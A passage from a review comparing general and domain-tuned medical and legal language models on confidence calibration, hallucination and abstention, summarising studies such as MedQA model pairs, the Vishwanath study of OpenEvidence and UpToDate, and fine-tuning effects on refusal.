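The jargon test also has a weakness that could make UltraMedical look worse than it is. The terms come from a dataset in which medical experts had marked words that people with no more than a seventh-grade education would find hard. Keng and Sun used software to relabel a term as ordinary if its medical definition resembled a non-medical dictionary definition. The experts had therefore marked every "ordinary" word in the test as difficult, so some of UltraMedical's 367 false positives may be defensible. UltraMedical was also overconfident on the definition test, which doesn't have this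 problem.

However, this comparison covers one pair of models, and their training differed in more than subject matter. It shows only that one medical training recipe produced a worse-calibrated model than Meta's general recipe did.

### Seven more pairs

A broader set of pairs gave a different result. *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?* (Alkaeed, Qayyum and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. They included seven pairs, each made up of a general and a medical model of similar size from the same family. The test used 100 questions from MedQA, a set of US medical licensing questions, and 100 from DiagnosisQA. Confidence was the probability of the chosen option letter divided by the total probability of all five letters.

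They report average confidence and accuracy but no ECE. Subtracting accuracy from confidence gives a rough measure of overconfidence. ECE is at least as large as this gap, and larger when overconfidence at some confidence levels offsets underconfidence at others. The table shows the results for MedQA, with the gap in percentage points.

| General model → medical model | General: accuracy / confidence | Medical: accuracy / confidence | Gap, general → medical |
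|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B → MedQwen2.5 | 29% / 42% | 29% / 41% | +13 → +12 |
| Qwen2.5-3B → MedQwen2.5 | 40% / 90% | 40% / 90% | +50 → +50 |
| Qwen2.5-7B → MedQwen2.5 | 49% / 89% | 52% / 60% | +40 → +8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B → MedLLaMA3.2 | 54% / 51% | 55% / 58% | −3 → +3 |
| Mistral-7B → BioMistral | 38% / 91% | 36% / 58% | +53 → +22 |
| Llama-3.1-8B → MedLLaMA3 | 66% / 62% | 51% / 70% | −4 → +19 |
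| Qwen3-8B → Qwen3-Biomedical | 56% / 69% | 72% / 73% | +13 → +1 |

The medical model was much less overconfident in three pairs, clearly more overconfident in one, and little different in the other three. With only 100 questions, each accuracy figure has a standard error of up to five points, so the small differences mean little. The large ones mostly reappeared on DiagnosisQA, where the gap fell from 17 points to −1 for Qwen2.5-7B and from 38 to 11 for Mistral, and rose from 0 to 11 for Llama-3.1-8B. The exception was Qwen3-8B, whose gap rose slightly, from 3 to 7.

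The effect of medical tuning seems to depend on how well calibrated the general model already was. Llama-3.1-8B was close to calibrated on average, so further training had little to improve. Tuning made its calibration worse, which agrees with the results of Keng and Sun, who used the same general model. Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B had much more room for improvement, because they gave about 90% confidence to answers that were right less than half the time. Tuning improved calibration in Mistral-7B, so whether a study finds that medical tuning helps or harms calibration can depend on which general model it tests.

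The reasons for the smaller gaps also differ. BioMistral's accuracy was about the same as Mistral's, so nearly all the improvement came from lower confidence. Qwen3-Biomedical was slightly more confident than Qwen3-8B, and its gap shrank because it got 16 more questions right. MedLLaMA3 had lower accuracy and higher confidence than Llama-3.1-8B.

Alkaeed and colleagues mainly tested whether rewording a question changes the answer. They made 1,761 rewordings, and three language-inference models, two further language models and a clinician checked that these kept the clinical meaning. Depending on the model, between 15% and 37% of MedQA questions had at least one rewording that turned a right answer wrong or a wrong one right. Average confidence moved by only 4 to 9 percentage points between wordings. Neither general nor domain-tuned models were consistently more stable. Qwen3-Biomedical, whose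 average confidence almost matched its accuracy, had the highest share of unstable questions, at 37%. Good average calibration on one wording doesn't mean a model's confidence will track its errors on another.

### Why calibration and discrimination come apart

The pairs above show only whether confidence is too high or too low on average. Testoni and Calixto (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, also measured discrimination, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. They gave ten open models 1,810 exam questions from eleven specialties, ranging from cardiology to speech-language pathology. Six models were general, two were trained for step-by-step reasoning and two were biomedical. Semantic entropy over ten sampled answers was the best confidence measure overall. Neither the biomedical nor the reasoning models gave consistently better uncertainty estimates than the general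 ones.

Two pairs of models in their results are nearly matched, except that the medical models come from Llama 3 and the general ones from the later Llama 3.1. The figures below are from a run in which sampling was more random than in the main one. The overall ranking of models was much the same in both runs.

| Model | Kind | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | General | 58% | 0.048 | 0.81 |
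| Bio-Medical-Llama-3-8B | Medical | 67% | 0.030 | 0.78 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | General | 78% | 0.040 | 0.87 |
| OpenBioLLM-70B | Medical | 70% | 0.093 | 0.86 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | General | 42% | 0.101 | 0.87 |

The medical model has the lower ECE at 8 billion parameters and the higher ECE at 70 billion. In both pairs, the model with the lower ECE is also about eight points more accurate, so accuracy may account for some of the difference in ECE. Discrimination is slightly worse for the medical model in both pairs.

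Llama-3.2-3B gets fewer than half the questions right and has the highest ECE in the table, yet it discriminates as well as Llama-3.1-70B. This could happen if a small model's sampled answers agree when it has the relevant knowledge and vary when it doesn't. Right answers would then rank above wrong ones, even if the level of agreement didn't match the share of answers that are right.

A strong model can have the opposite problem. If all its samples agree on every question, as with the invented Model B, its confidence is as high on its few errors as on its correct answers. Testoni and Calixto saw something similar in three OpenAI models from the GPT-4 generation, which were accurate and well calibrated but sometimes worse than much smaller open models at distinguishing their correct answers from their errors.

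Results also varied within medicine. On questions about procedures and operations, OpenBioLLM-70B was the most accurate of the ten models, at 71.5%, but it had the worst calibration and discrimination of the models whose uncertainty Testoni and Calixto broke down by question type. A buyer who looked only at accuracy would therefore choose it for procedure questions, where its confidence was least useful. The model did well in biomedical engineering and less well in cardiology and infectious diseases.

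Another method, conformal prediction, reversed the ranking of the 70-billion-parameter pair. It replaces a single answer with a set of options meant to contain the right one at a chosen rate, here 90%. On the six common specialties, OpenBioLLM's sets contained the right answer 90.1% of the time and held 1.40 options on average. Llama-3.1-70B's sets were smaller, at 1.08 options, but contained the right answer only 85.5% of the time, so by this measure the general model was the overconfident one. Neither this result nor the 8-billion-parameter pair fits Testoni and Calixto's remark that biomedical models often appear overconfident, probably because of domain tuning.

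### Comparisons between unrelated models

Studies that compare less similar models find larger differences, but these are harder to interpret. Du, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration for Multimodal LLMs*, asked models 1,179 closed-ended questions about medical images and had them state their confidence. The average ECE was 44.28% (0.44 on the scale used so far) for LLaVA-Med, a medical model, and 27.68% for Molmo, a general one. Du and colleagues infer that supervised fine-tuning on medical data may impair calibration.

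Those two models differ in origin as well as specialisation, because Molmo comes from a separate project at the research institute Ai2. LLaVA-NeXT is a closer comparison, since it belongs to the same family as LLaVA-Med and also uses a 7-billion-parameter Mistral language model. Its ECE was 32.70%, which reduces the difference from 17 points to 12. The gap between LLaVA-Med and LLaVA-NeXT ranged from 4 to 22 points across the three question sets.

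Another medical model, MedVLM-R1, had the lowest ECE, 25.62%, so medical training in general can't explain LLaVA-Med's result. Supervised fine-tuning might still explain it, because MedVLM-R1's developers used reinforcement learning. However, all four models, medical and general, had AUROCs between 0.49 and 0.56, which is close to chance, so their stated confidence was almost useless for finding wrong answers.

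Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Fact or Guesswork?*, found the opposite for medical models. They turned entries in a large medical database into simple statements, such as that a certain drug is unsafe for people with a certain disease, and asked models whether each was true. Two medical models, Meditron-7B and MeLLaMA-13B, had calibration curves closer to the ideal than those of general models from the Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Phi families. Li, Wang and colleagues still called Meditron's calibration "far from satisfactory" because it was overconfident in the middle of the confidence range. MeLLaMA was well calibrated above 50% confidence and overconfident below it.

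They compared the curves by eye and did not compute ECE. The general models had between 3 and 8 billion parameters, and the medical ones had 7 and 13 billion. The medical models were also far more accurate, at 82% and 83%, while the open general families averaged between 59% and 71%. Three of every four statements were false, so a model that always answered "false" would have scored 75%, more than any of those families. The general models did poorly on the task itself, so their curves are weak evidence of how a general model with the same medical knowledge would report its confidence.

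Specialisation can also mean training a small model for one narrow task. *Error Detection for PET/CT Radiology Reports* (2026) compares small classifiers trained to detect errors in scan reports with general models that received only a prompt. The classifiers with at least six layers had an ECE of about 0.03, though a four-layer version had 0.165. The general models, with 27 to 70 billion parameters, ranged from 0.085 to 0.185. A classifier can learn from labelled examples how common errors are, while a prompted model has to estimate this rate without that training. These results support task-specific training with labelled data, but they don't show whether tuning a chatbot on medical text improves its calibration.

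### Poor calibration can mean too little confidence

A rise in expected calibration error (ECE) during fine-tuning doesn't always mean overconfidence. In *Medical Feature Extraction From Clinical Examination Notes* (2025), Abumelha, AL-Ghamdi and colleagues trained Mistral Nemo, a general model, to find particular symptoms and facts in notes written by medical students. The first phase taught it the task from examples, and the second penalised it for errors made with high confidence.

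Over five rounds of the second phase, using 100 notes, ECE rose from 0.060 to 0.147 while the Brier score improved from 0.087 to 0.036. The model's average confidence stayed at 0.84, but its performance, measured by how closely the extracted text overlapped with the correct text, rose from 0.819 to 0.986. This left the model underconfident by 0.146, which accounts for almost all of the final ECE. The Brier score improved because it also depends on how good the answers are.

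Underconfidence is usually safer than overconfidence in medicine, as Abumelha and colleagues argue, but a reviewer who checked every extraction below 90% confidence would spend much of the time confirming correct ones. The confidence scores may also be flat partly because the method adjusted them for length and added random noise to them during training. The two ECE figures are from the start and end of the second phase, so they don't show whether the tuned model was better or worse calibrated than the original Mistral Nemo.

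### Law

In law, few calibration results compare matched general and specialised models, and most of those come from BERT models. BERT is a small language model, released in 2018, that developers usually fine-tune to classify text. LegalBERT has the same design but was pretrained on legal text, so comparing the two tests the effect of specialised pretraining.

Results in law are as mixed as in medicine. *Parameter-Efficient Legal Domain Adaptation* (2022) reports ECE after fine-tuning a general model and LegalBERT on small legal datasets. LegalBERT was better calibrated on questions from a legal forum, Law Stack Exchange (0.165 against the general model's 0.243), and on cases from the European Court of Human Rights (0.245 against 0.320). It was far worse on legal questions from Reddit (0.454 against 0.158). The paper's explanation is that legal models are better calibrated when questions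 are well formulated. If that is right, a legal model's confidence would be least reliable for members of the public who describe their problems in everyday language.

Two studies of European Court of Human Rights cases offer limited further evidence. In *The Craft of Selective Prediction* (2024), ordinary BERT did worst on both the rarely and the frequently violated articles of the human rights convention, and the paper concludes that good calibration needs legal pretraining. *Through the Lens of Split Vote* (2024) found LegalBERT slightly more accurate than BERT. After training on the judges' vote splits, BERT had a slightly lower ECE and LegalBERT a slightly higher one. The paper also warns that ECE is a poor measure where experts disagree. If judges split 6 to 3, a model that gives the majority outcome a probability of 67% matches the split, but ECE treats the outcome as simply right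 or wrong.

These classifiers are much smaller than today's chatbots and don't write answers, so their results may not carry over. *Large Legal Fictions* (2024) tested four general models that do write answers and found all four overconfident on legal queries, with ECEs from 0.057 for Google's PaLM 2 to 0.421 for Meta's Llama 2. That range shows how much the choice of general model can affect a comparison with a specialist. The four models are now several generations old.

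The table below sets out the comparisons by how closely the models match. None of them covers finance, chemistry or code.

| Study | Field | How closely matched | Measure | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keng and Sun | Medicine | One pair with the same design and size, but different tuning | Calibration curves | Medical model worse |
| Alkaeed and colleagues | Medicine | Seven pairs from the same families, of similar size | Average confidence minus accuracy | On MedQA, medical model better in three, worse in one, similar in three |
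| Testoni and Calixto | Medicine | Two near-matched pairs | ECE and AUROC | ECE better at 8 billion parameters and worse at 70 billion; AUROC similar |
| Du and colleagues | Medical images | Not matched | ECE and AUROC, stated confidence | One medical model worst on ECE, another best |
| Li, Wang and colleagues | Medicine | Not matched | Calibration curves | Medical models better |
| *Error Detection for PET/CT Radiology Reports* | Radiology | Not matched | ECE | Most specialist classifiers better |
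| Abumelha and colleagues | Medicine | Stages of training one model | ECE and Brier score | ECE worse through underconfidence; Brier score better |
| *Parameter-Efficient Legal Domain Adaptation* | Law | Same datasets, different starting models | ECE | Legal model better on two datasets, worse on one |
| *The Craft of Selective Prediction* | Law | General against legal pretraining | Confidence in case classification | Legal pretraining better |
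| *Through the Lens of Split Vote* | Law | BERT against LegalBERT | Change in ECE after training on vote splits | Little change in either |

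## Do specialist systems hallucinate more, or abstain less, in their own field?

In most comparisons, domain-tuned medical models hallucinate more than general models on medical questions, but the general models are usually newer and stronger. When physicians compared a medical model with a general model of the same family and size, they found slightly fewer factual errors in the medical model's answers. For specialist products, tests from 2026 gave conflicting results on whether their answers are better or worse than those of general models, and the one test that counted hallucinations found no detectable difference. One leading clinical product declines far more questions than general models do, while another declines about as few as they do.

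### Domain-tuned models and hallucination

In *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025) tested seven general and four medical models on seven tasks covering medical reasoning and biomedical information retrieval. They counted a response as a hallucination if it was factually wrong, illogical or unsupported by clinical evidence in a way that could change a clinical decision. In the revised version, the median general model gave hallucination-free responses 76.6% of the time and the median medical model 51.3%. The estimated difference was 25.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 18.7 to 31.3, p = 0.012).

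Kim and colleagues infer that safety comes from reasoning ability and the broad knowledge models acquire in large-scale pretraining, not from narrow optimisation. Their data are compatible with this but don't separate breadth from the other differences between the two groups. The p-value shows only that the groups differ. If the four medical models were also the four smallest, using the same test to compare the four smallest models with the rest would give the same p-value.

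The first version of the paper described the pattern partly by the models' age. Recent models such as o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash started with high resistance to hallucination, while earlier models, including the medical ones, often started low. The recent models also differ in post-training, as o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 learned to reason step by step through reinforcement learning. Asking a model to reason before answering reduced hallucinations in these experiments, which suggests that reasoning ability accounts for some of the gap. A model could have that ability with or without unusually broad pretraining.

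The definition of hallucination also matters, because it covers almost any error with clinical consequences. A model with more medical knowledge will therefore score better even if it abstains no more often. The 25-point gap is probably due in large part to a difference in accuracy.

The effects of model age and specialisation are just as hard to separate in *Readable but Not Controllable* (2026), which measured hallucination in three medical models and one general model on about 21,000 questions each. The table lists the models by the release date of their underlying general model.

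| Model tested | Kind | Base model and release date | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PMC-LLaMA-7B | Medical | Llama, February 2023 | 57% |
| Meditron-7B | Medical | Llama 2, July 2023 | 56% |
| BioMistral-7B | Medical | Mistral-7B, September 2023 | 45% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | General | Llama 3.1, July 2024 | 21% |

The rate falls with each newer base model. The only general model is also the newest, so these figures would look much the same if medical tuning had no effect. The two oldest models could barely do some of the tasks. On MedQA, for example, their hallucination rates were 74% and 75%, about what random guessing among four options would produce. On one set of questions about research abstracts, all four models had rates between 2% and 7%, so the size of the gap also depends heavily on the task.

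Gemma 3 4B and MedGemma 4B allow a much closer comparison, because they have the same size and family. Google made MedGemma by training its general Gemma 3 models further on medical data. In *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications*, three physicians rated each answer to a set of open-ended medical questions. They rated 18.5% of Gemma 3 4B's answers as inaccurate, against 15.4% of MedGemma 4B's. The difference is small, and according to the paper, raters vary and results depend on the application. The study also comes from Google, which made both models. Still, the difference is in the opposite direction to the gap that Kim and colleagues found.

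MedGemma also did well in a test of advice on HIV care. Cardenal-Antolin, Fellay and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support*, gave seven general and three medical models open-ended questions that ranged from basic facts to complex patient histories. Some of the histories contained false information designed to bias the answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest overall, followed by Claude 3.5 Sonnet and MedGemma-27B. MedGemma-27B outscored the general Gemma 3 27B, which is the same size, and the other two medical models, Meditron 3 and Med42 v2, which each had 70 billion parameters.

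Medical models therefore had no consistent advantage or disadvantage in the HIV test. Cardenal-Antolin and colleagues caution that the medical and general models also differ in architecture generation, training scale and overall capability. The same caution applies to Kim and colleagues' results, in which MedGemma looks weak next to Google's largest models but slightly better than the small general model that shares its design.

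The HIV scores are only indirect evidence about hallucination. GPT-4o graded each answer from 0 to 5 on comprehension, reasoning, recall, demographic bias and potential harm. Four clinicians checked its grading on nine answers, but all nine came from general models, so the check doesn't show whether GPT-4o grades medical models fairly. Every model had instructions not to share false information if it didn't know the answer, but the scores don't separate declining to answer from answering badly.

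*MedVH* used six types of task to test for hallucination and found more of it in medical vision-language models than in general ones, although the medical models did better on standard medical tasks. This result is the hardest to explain by general capability, because if lower ability were the whole explanation, the medical models should have done worse on both kinds of test. The paper says the medical models were fine-tuned on small datasets, which may have taught them to produce expected answers without teaching them to notice when an image doesn't support one. The result doesn't show that text models fine-tuned on medical data behave the same way.

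### Declining questions that have no answer

A model can reduce its hallucinations by knowing more or by declining to answer more often. To measure the second, researchers need questions that a model should decline to answer.

In *Large Language Models lack essential metacognition for reliable medical reasoning*, Griot, Hemptinne and colleagues (2025) introduced such a test, MetaMedQA. They added unanswerable questions, including some about an organ that doesn't exist, to a set of multiple-choice medical questions. They also removed the correct option from some questions, and let models answer that no option was right or that they did not know. They tested twelve models, including small medical ones and general ones. Models of both kinds gave confident answers when the correct option was missing, and they consistently failed to recognise what they did not know. Because nearly every model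 failed, the test can't show which kind of training is better, but it does show that medical tuning had not solved the problem.

Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Abstain*, separated two things that might make a model decline, a missing fact and an explicit invitation to abstain. They started from MedQA and from a private set of clinical questions made by the company AMBOSS, and gave each question in four forms:

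- the original question, with no option to abstain
- the original question, with an abstention option in a random position
- the question with a key detail removed, and no option to abstain
- the question with a key detail removed, and an abstention option

GPT-4.1-mini selected the details to remove, which might include the laboratory result that distinguishes two diseases. Without that result, a well-calibrated model should become less certain and abstain rather than answer.

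Machcha and colleagues measured uncertainty with conformal prediction, which produces a set of answer options, again calibrated to include the right one 90% of the time. A larger set means more uncertainty. Removing the key detail enlarged the sets only a little, while adding an abstention option enlarged them much more. The models abstained most when both changes were made. So most models became more cautious when abstaining was presented as acceptable, but responded only weakly when information they needed was missing.

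Part of the larger effect may arise simply because the abstention option gives the prediction set one more possible member. That doesn't affect the finding that models responded weakly to missing details, which is more worrying for medicine because patients rarely give a complete history at once. Larger and instruction-tuned models weren't consistently better at abstaining, and worked examples in the prompt and step-by-step reasoning made little difference. For some models, including GPT-4.1, the abstention option did not always increase uncertainty.

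The main results are averages over all the models tested, so they don't show whether domain-tuned models abstain more or less than general ones. They do show that a comparison would have to use the same answer format for both. A medical model given "I don't know" as an option could look more honest than a general model without that option, even if the two have the same knowledge.

*MedHallu* (2025) tested a related ability, using 10,000 medical questions to measure whether models can detect hallucinations in answers they are given. When the prompt supplied relevant medical knowledge, general models could outperform medical ones. Adding a "not sure" option made the models' verdicts more precise. Detecting errors in a given answer is a different task from avoiding them when generating one, but a general model given the right document may lose little by not having further training in the field.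 Specialist products are built on a similar idea.

### A direct test of two clinical products

OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI answer doctors' questions using a search over clinical literature. OpenEvidence is a start-up, while UpToDate is a long-established medical reference owned by the publisher Wolters Kluwer. Neither company fully discloses how its system works, so results for the two products can't show the effect of domain tuning.

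In *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks*, Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) compared both products with three general models. In the much revised version that *Nature Medicine* published in June 2026, the general models were GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, all with search switched on. The clinical products could also search, so neither side had to rely on memory alone.

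All five systems answered 500 MedQA questions and 500 prompts from HealthBench, a set of health conversations that OpenAI released with scoring criteria written by physicians. The general models scored higher on both. GPT-5.2's lead was statistically significant on every HealthBench theme except "responding under uncertainty". The general model's advantage was least clear on the skill that matters most here, though this doesn't show that the clinical products were equally good at it.

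For a third test, Vishwanath and colleagues sampled 100 questions that clinicians at NYU Langone Health, a New York hospital system, had put to its internal version of GPT during routine care. They added a sixth system, the AI Overview that appears above Google's search results. Twelve US physicians rated the answers without knowing which system had written them. Three physicians rated each answer for correctness, completeness, safety and clarity on a scale from 1 to 4, and also marked any harmful content or hallucination. The journal's *Peer Review File*, which contains the referees' reports and the replies to them, gives these results:

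| System | Kind | Mean rating (1–4) | Questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | General model | 3.62 | 1–3% |
| GPT-5.2 | General model | 3.54 | 1–3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | General model | 3.52 | 1–3% |
| Google AI Overview | General search summary | 3.27 | 6% |
| OpenEvidence | Specialist product | 3.24 | 1–3% |
| UpToDate Expert AI | Specialist product | 3.17 | 19% |

All twelve physicians ranked the three general models above the two clinical products. Their ratings of individual answers agreed only modestly, though most disagreements were between neighbouring scores. OpenEvidence did worst on clarity, with a mean of 2.84, and Vishwanath and colleagues suggest that its weakness was communication rather than knowledge. But clarity can't explain the whole gap. If the overall rating is a plain average of the four scores, OpenEvidence's other three average about 3.37, still below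 the general models' overall ratings.

The systems did not differ detectably in harmful content (P = 0.55) or hallucination (P = 0.42). The hallucination result could mean that the products hallucinate no more than general models, but it is more likely that the study was too small to tell. The test statistic, Cochran's Q, was 5.00 for hallucinations. With six systems, a single hallucination among all 600 answers would produce exactly that value, as would four on different questions if one system had two and two others had one each. Larger totals can also produce it, but the physicians' near-perfect agreement when marking hallucinations suggests that they seldom marked any.

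The study rules out a very large difference in hallucination rates between these systems on questions of this kind, but it recorded too few hallucinations to distinguish a rate of 1% from one of 3%. A system that produced none in 100 answers could still have a true rate of 3%. The difference between 1% and 3% would matter at the scale on which doctors use these products.

### Is a refusal honesty or a scope filter?

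UpToDate refused to answer 19 of 100 questions, the clearest difference in abstention between a specialist product and general models. Vishwanath and colleagues reported refusal rates as a proxy for how the systems handled uncertainty, after a referee objected that the first version of the study hadn't assessed this. But systems can also refuse for reasons unrelated to uncertainty.

The product may abstain because it searches its library and finds nothing relevant. It may also apply a scope filter, a rule that excludes certain topics or kinds of request regardless of whether the product could answer them. Or it may retrieve something relevant but abstain because the model's confidence in its answer falls below a threshold. Only this last kind of refusal would show that the model can tell which of its answers are likely to be wrong.

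AusDoc's *‘Irredeemable flaws’* describes UpToDate Expert AI and OpenEvidence as drawing only on clinical sources, which makes the first two explanations plausible for UpToDate. The questions also came from users of a general chatbot, who had no reason to keep to subjects that a reference work covers. But OpenEvidence refused only 1–3% of the same questions, so a clinical library alone doesn't lead to frequent refusals. The difference in refusal rates must come from what each library contains or from what each product does when its search finds little.

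The overall refusal rates can't settle this, but the other systems' answers could help. Each general model refused at most three of the 100 questions, so each answered at least 16 of the 19 that UpToDate refused. If physicians rated most of those answers highly, UpToDate was declining questions that had good answers, and its refusals reflect the limits of its library or its rules. If the general models did badly on those questions, its refusals were justified.

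Refusals also affect the quality ratings. The study reports 1,800 ratings, which is three for each of 100 answers from six systems, so the physicians must have rated the refusals too. If every refusal got the lowest score, UpToDate's remaining answers averaged about 3.68, slightly above Gemini's overall mean. If refusals averaged 2, the remaining answers averaged about 3.44, below all three general models. UpToDate's last place could therefore be due to weaker answers, more frequent refusals or both. As with the invented models C and D, the ranking depends on how heavily refusals are penalised.

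### The dispute over the study

OpenEvidence demanded a retraction of the study and a public apology, Spichak (2026) reports in *Generalist Versus Specialist*. The journal's referees had already raised several of OpenEvidence's objections.

One objection to the study by Vishwanath and colleagues is contamination, since models may have seen the test questions and answers in training. MedQA and HealthBench are both public, and general models train on much of the public web. In *Clinical chatbots are taking medicine by storm. Should doctors trust them?* (Palmer, 2026), Daniel Nadler, the head of OpenEvidence, says the study compared models that had the answers in their training data with one whose makers had chosen to leave them out. Vishwanath and colleagues accept that exposure is possible, but reply that the NYU questions had never been public and produced the same division between general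 models and clinical products. They also point out that makers of clinical systems advertise their own scores on tests of this type. In September 2026 OpenEvidence announced that its new Darwin model had scored 100% on MedQA (Bruce, 2026, *OpenEvidence's new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark*).

Another objection is that the grading favoured the general models. In the first version, an OpenAI model graded answers on an OpenAI benchmark, and another OpenAI model scored highest. The revised version replaced the single grader with a majority vote of GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. This reduces the influence of any one company, but all three graders were also among the models being tested. Peter Bonis, the chief medical officer at Wolters Kluwer Health, told Palmer that automated graders tend to favour answers that resemble their own. OpenEvidence also complained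 that HealthBench rewards style. Kucharski's *Benchmark bickering* quotes its example of an answer that lost 20% for omitting a particular email header. The referee who had objected most strongly to the grading still saw some circularity after the revision, and wanted the physicians' ratings to be the main evidence, with HealthBench as a supplement. That seems right, and the physicians' ratings are also the only part of the study that counted hallucinations.

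The test conditions also differed. The researchers queried the general models through a programming interface with fixed settings. The clinical products offered no such access, so the researchers typed each question into a web page, where hidden instructions and length limits can affect the answer. Some of the products' answers date from September and November 2025, while the general models' answers date from February 2026. Vishwanath and colleagues acknowledge the difference in access as a limitation imposed by the companies' policies. They also say they can't explain why the products did worse, because the companies keep their systems' designs private.

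UpToDate objected mainly to the NYU questions, calling the sample small and impossible to reproduce, and said the study lacked a rigorous clinical standard for correct answers. OpenEvidence added that the researchers had not explained how they selected the questions and that NYU was building its own clinical model. It also alleged a conflict of interest, saying it had turned down the researchers' request for access to its system to power a competing product. Eric Oermann, the senior researcher on the study, replied that the team stands by its results and had disclosed relevant interests as the journal and the university require.

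The sample size is the most serious of these objections for hallucination and abstention. The study did not find that the clinical products hallucinate more, so the alleged conflict of interest matters less here. During review, Vishwanath and colleagues narrowed their conclusion to say that scale, alignment and reasoning across subjects may matter more than domain-specific tuning "for particular tasks", and that specialisation may help elsewhere.

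### Tests that favoured the clinical products

Three days after the study appeared, OpenEvidence approached another group of researchers about a new comparison. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) had 149 physicians blindly compare its answers with those of three leading general models. The comparison used 620 questions that doctors in 30 specialties had put to OpenEvidence, and 187 from HealthBench. On the questions from its own users, OpenEvidence did better than the general models on five measures, including accuracy, source quality and how easily a reader could verify the answer. None of the researchers worked for OpenEvidence, but the company supplied the questions, helped to design and run the data collection, and paid the physicians.

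In each study, the questions came from users of one kind of system, and that kind of system performed better. Doctors learn what a tool is good at and ask it questions that suit it. The NYU clinicians had asked GPT short questions, while the questions to OpenEvidence were far longer. Feng told Palmer that the choice of questions and the way physicians scored the answers might explain the opposite results. Both studies can be correct about their own questions, but neither shows which system would hallucinate less on questions chosen without regard to the tool.

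A third group, the research network ARISE, built a safety benchmark called NOHARM from consultations that doctors had sent to specialists. By Palmer's account, four clinical products, including OpenEvidence, made severe errors in 2.9% to 5.4% of cases, compared with 8.9% to 24.6% for the general models. This time the companies had given the researchers direct access. The differences among the four products weren't statistically significant, and UpToDate Expert AI didn't take part.

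NOHARM is the strongest recent evidence in favour of the clinical products, but it measures harm rather than hallucination. Most of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to recommend an essential test. An answer with such an omission can be dangerous even if every sentence in it is true. A product could therefore score well by giving fuller answers, without being any better at identifying questions it can't answer reliably. This kind of scoring can also penalise abstention, because a system that abstains on a hard case leaves out the essential recommendation too.

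OpenEvidence seems to rarely invent references, which is one type of hallucination, as one would expect of a system that retrieves them from a database. Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties*, checked all 4,979 references that it gave in response to 150 prompts and could not confirm that any were invented, though three abstracts had attribution errors. They did not check whether the references support the claims attached to them. A real paper cited for something it doesn't say may be harder to catch than an invented one, because a doctor who looks it up will find that it exists.

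In July 2026, OpenEvidence launched EvidenceGrade, an automated system that gives each answer a letter grade based on factors such as the design of the cited studies and the strength of their results. The grade rates the research behind an answer, not the probability that the answer is right. A system can misread an excellent trial, and it can correctly report that the evidence on a question is poor. If highly graded answers turn out to be wrong less often, the grade would also work as a measure of confidence, but this would need testing against answers that physicians have checked.

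### Legal research tools

An earlier paper, *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues at Stanford, 2024), tested whether document search removes hallucinations in legal research. Legal publishers were then promoting their AI research tools as a remedy for invented cases. The paper tested Lexis+ AI, two Thomson Reuters products and GPT-4 on about 200 legal questions. It counted an answer as a hallucination if it was false or cited a source that did not support it, so the test included errors that would be missed by only checking whether references exist.

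The legal products hallucinated less than the general model, but still often. The rate was about 17% for Lexis+ AI and for Thomson Reuters' Ask Practical Law AI, 33% for its Westlaw tool and 43% for GPT-4. In some of the hallucinated answers, the product had retrieved a real case but misstated the court's decision, or had relied on a ruling that a later court overturned.

Abstention accounts for some of the differences. Ask Practical Law AI had the same hallucination rate as Lexis+ AI, but it gave no complete answer to more than 60% of the questions. At most 40 questions in 100 therefore got a complete answer, and about 17 of those answers were hallucinations, which is more than four in ten. Abstaining so often did not make its remaining answers reliable, because the questions it declined were often not the ones it would have got wrong.

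These figures describe products and a general model from 2024, and GPT-4 answered without searching legal documents. The legal products' advantage could therefore come entirely from search rather than specialised training. General models can now search too, as they did in the study by Vishwanath and colleagues, so the gap between GPT-4 and the legal tools doesn't show how large the gap is today.

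## Does domain fine-tuning damage uncertainty reporting outside the domain?

Fine-tuning a model on one set of questions can make it answer unrelated questions that it should decline. In the most detailed experiment, the tuned model kept an internal signal that separated answerable from unanswerable questions, but its replies reflected that signal poorly. That experiment and most others like it tested models on trick questions, questions with no known answer, or tasks similar to the training task, so it is still unknown whether, for example, medical tuning affects a model's confidence about law. Training on deliberately false answers does much wider harm than training on correct ones.

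### Abstention after tuning

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know*, fine-tuned general models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on one of four question sets: two covering general knowledge (HotpotQA and Natural Questions) and two covering medicine and biomedicine (MedMCQA and BioASQ). They then tested the models on five collections, none of which is specifically medical, that mix answerable and unanswerable questions.

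They used two scores, and the table shows both for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after tuning. The refusal gap is the refusal rate on unanswerable questions minus the refusal rate on answerable ones. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of refused questions that were unanswerable) and recall (the share of unanswerable questions that the model refused).

| Test | Unanswerable questions | Tuned on HotpotQA: F1 / gap | Tuned on MedMCQA: F1 / gap |
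|---|---|---|---|
| FalseQA | Rest on a false premise | 56.5 / 23.3 | 58.5 / 28.6 |
| NEC | Ask about things that don't exist | 35.5 / 13.8 | 45.1 / 20.6 |
| RefuNQ | Designed to induce refusal | 32.4 / 17.1 | 52.4 / 29.6 |
| KUQ | Have no known answer | 68.5 / 50.1 | 67.5 / 48.1 |
| SelfAware | Have no definite answer | 67.0 / 51.1 | 62.7 / 45.9 |

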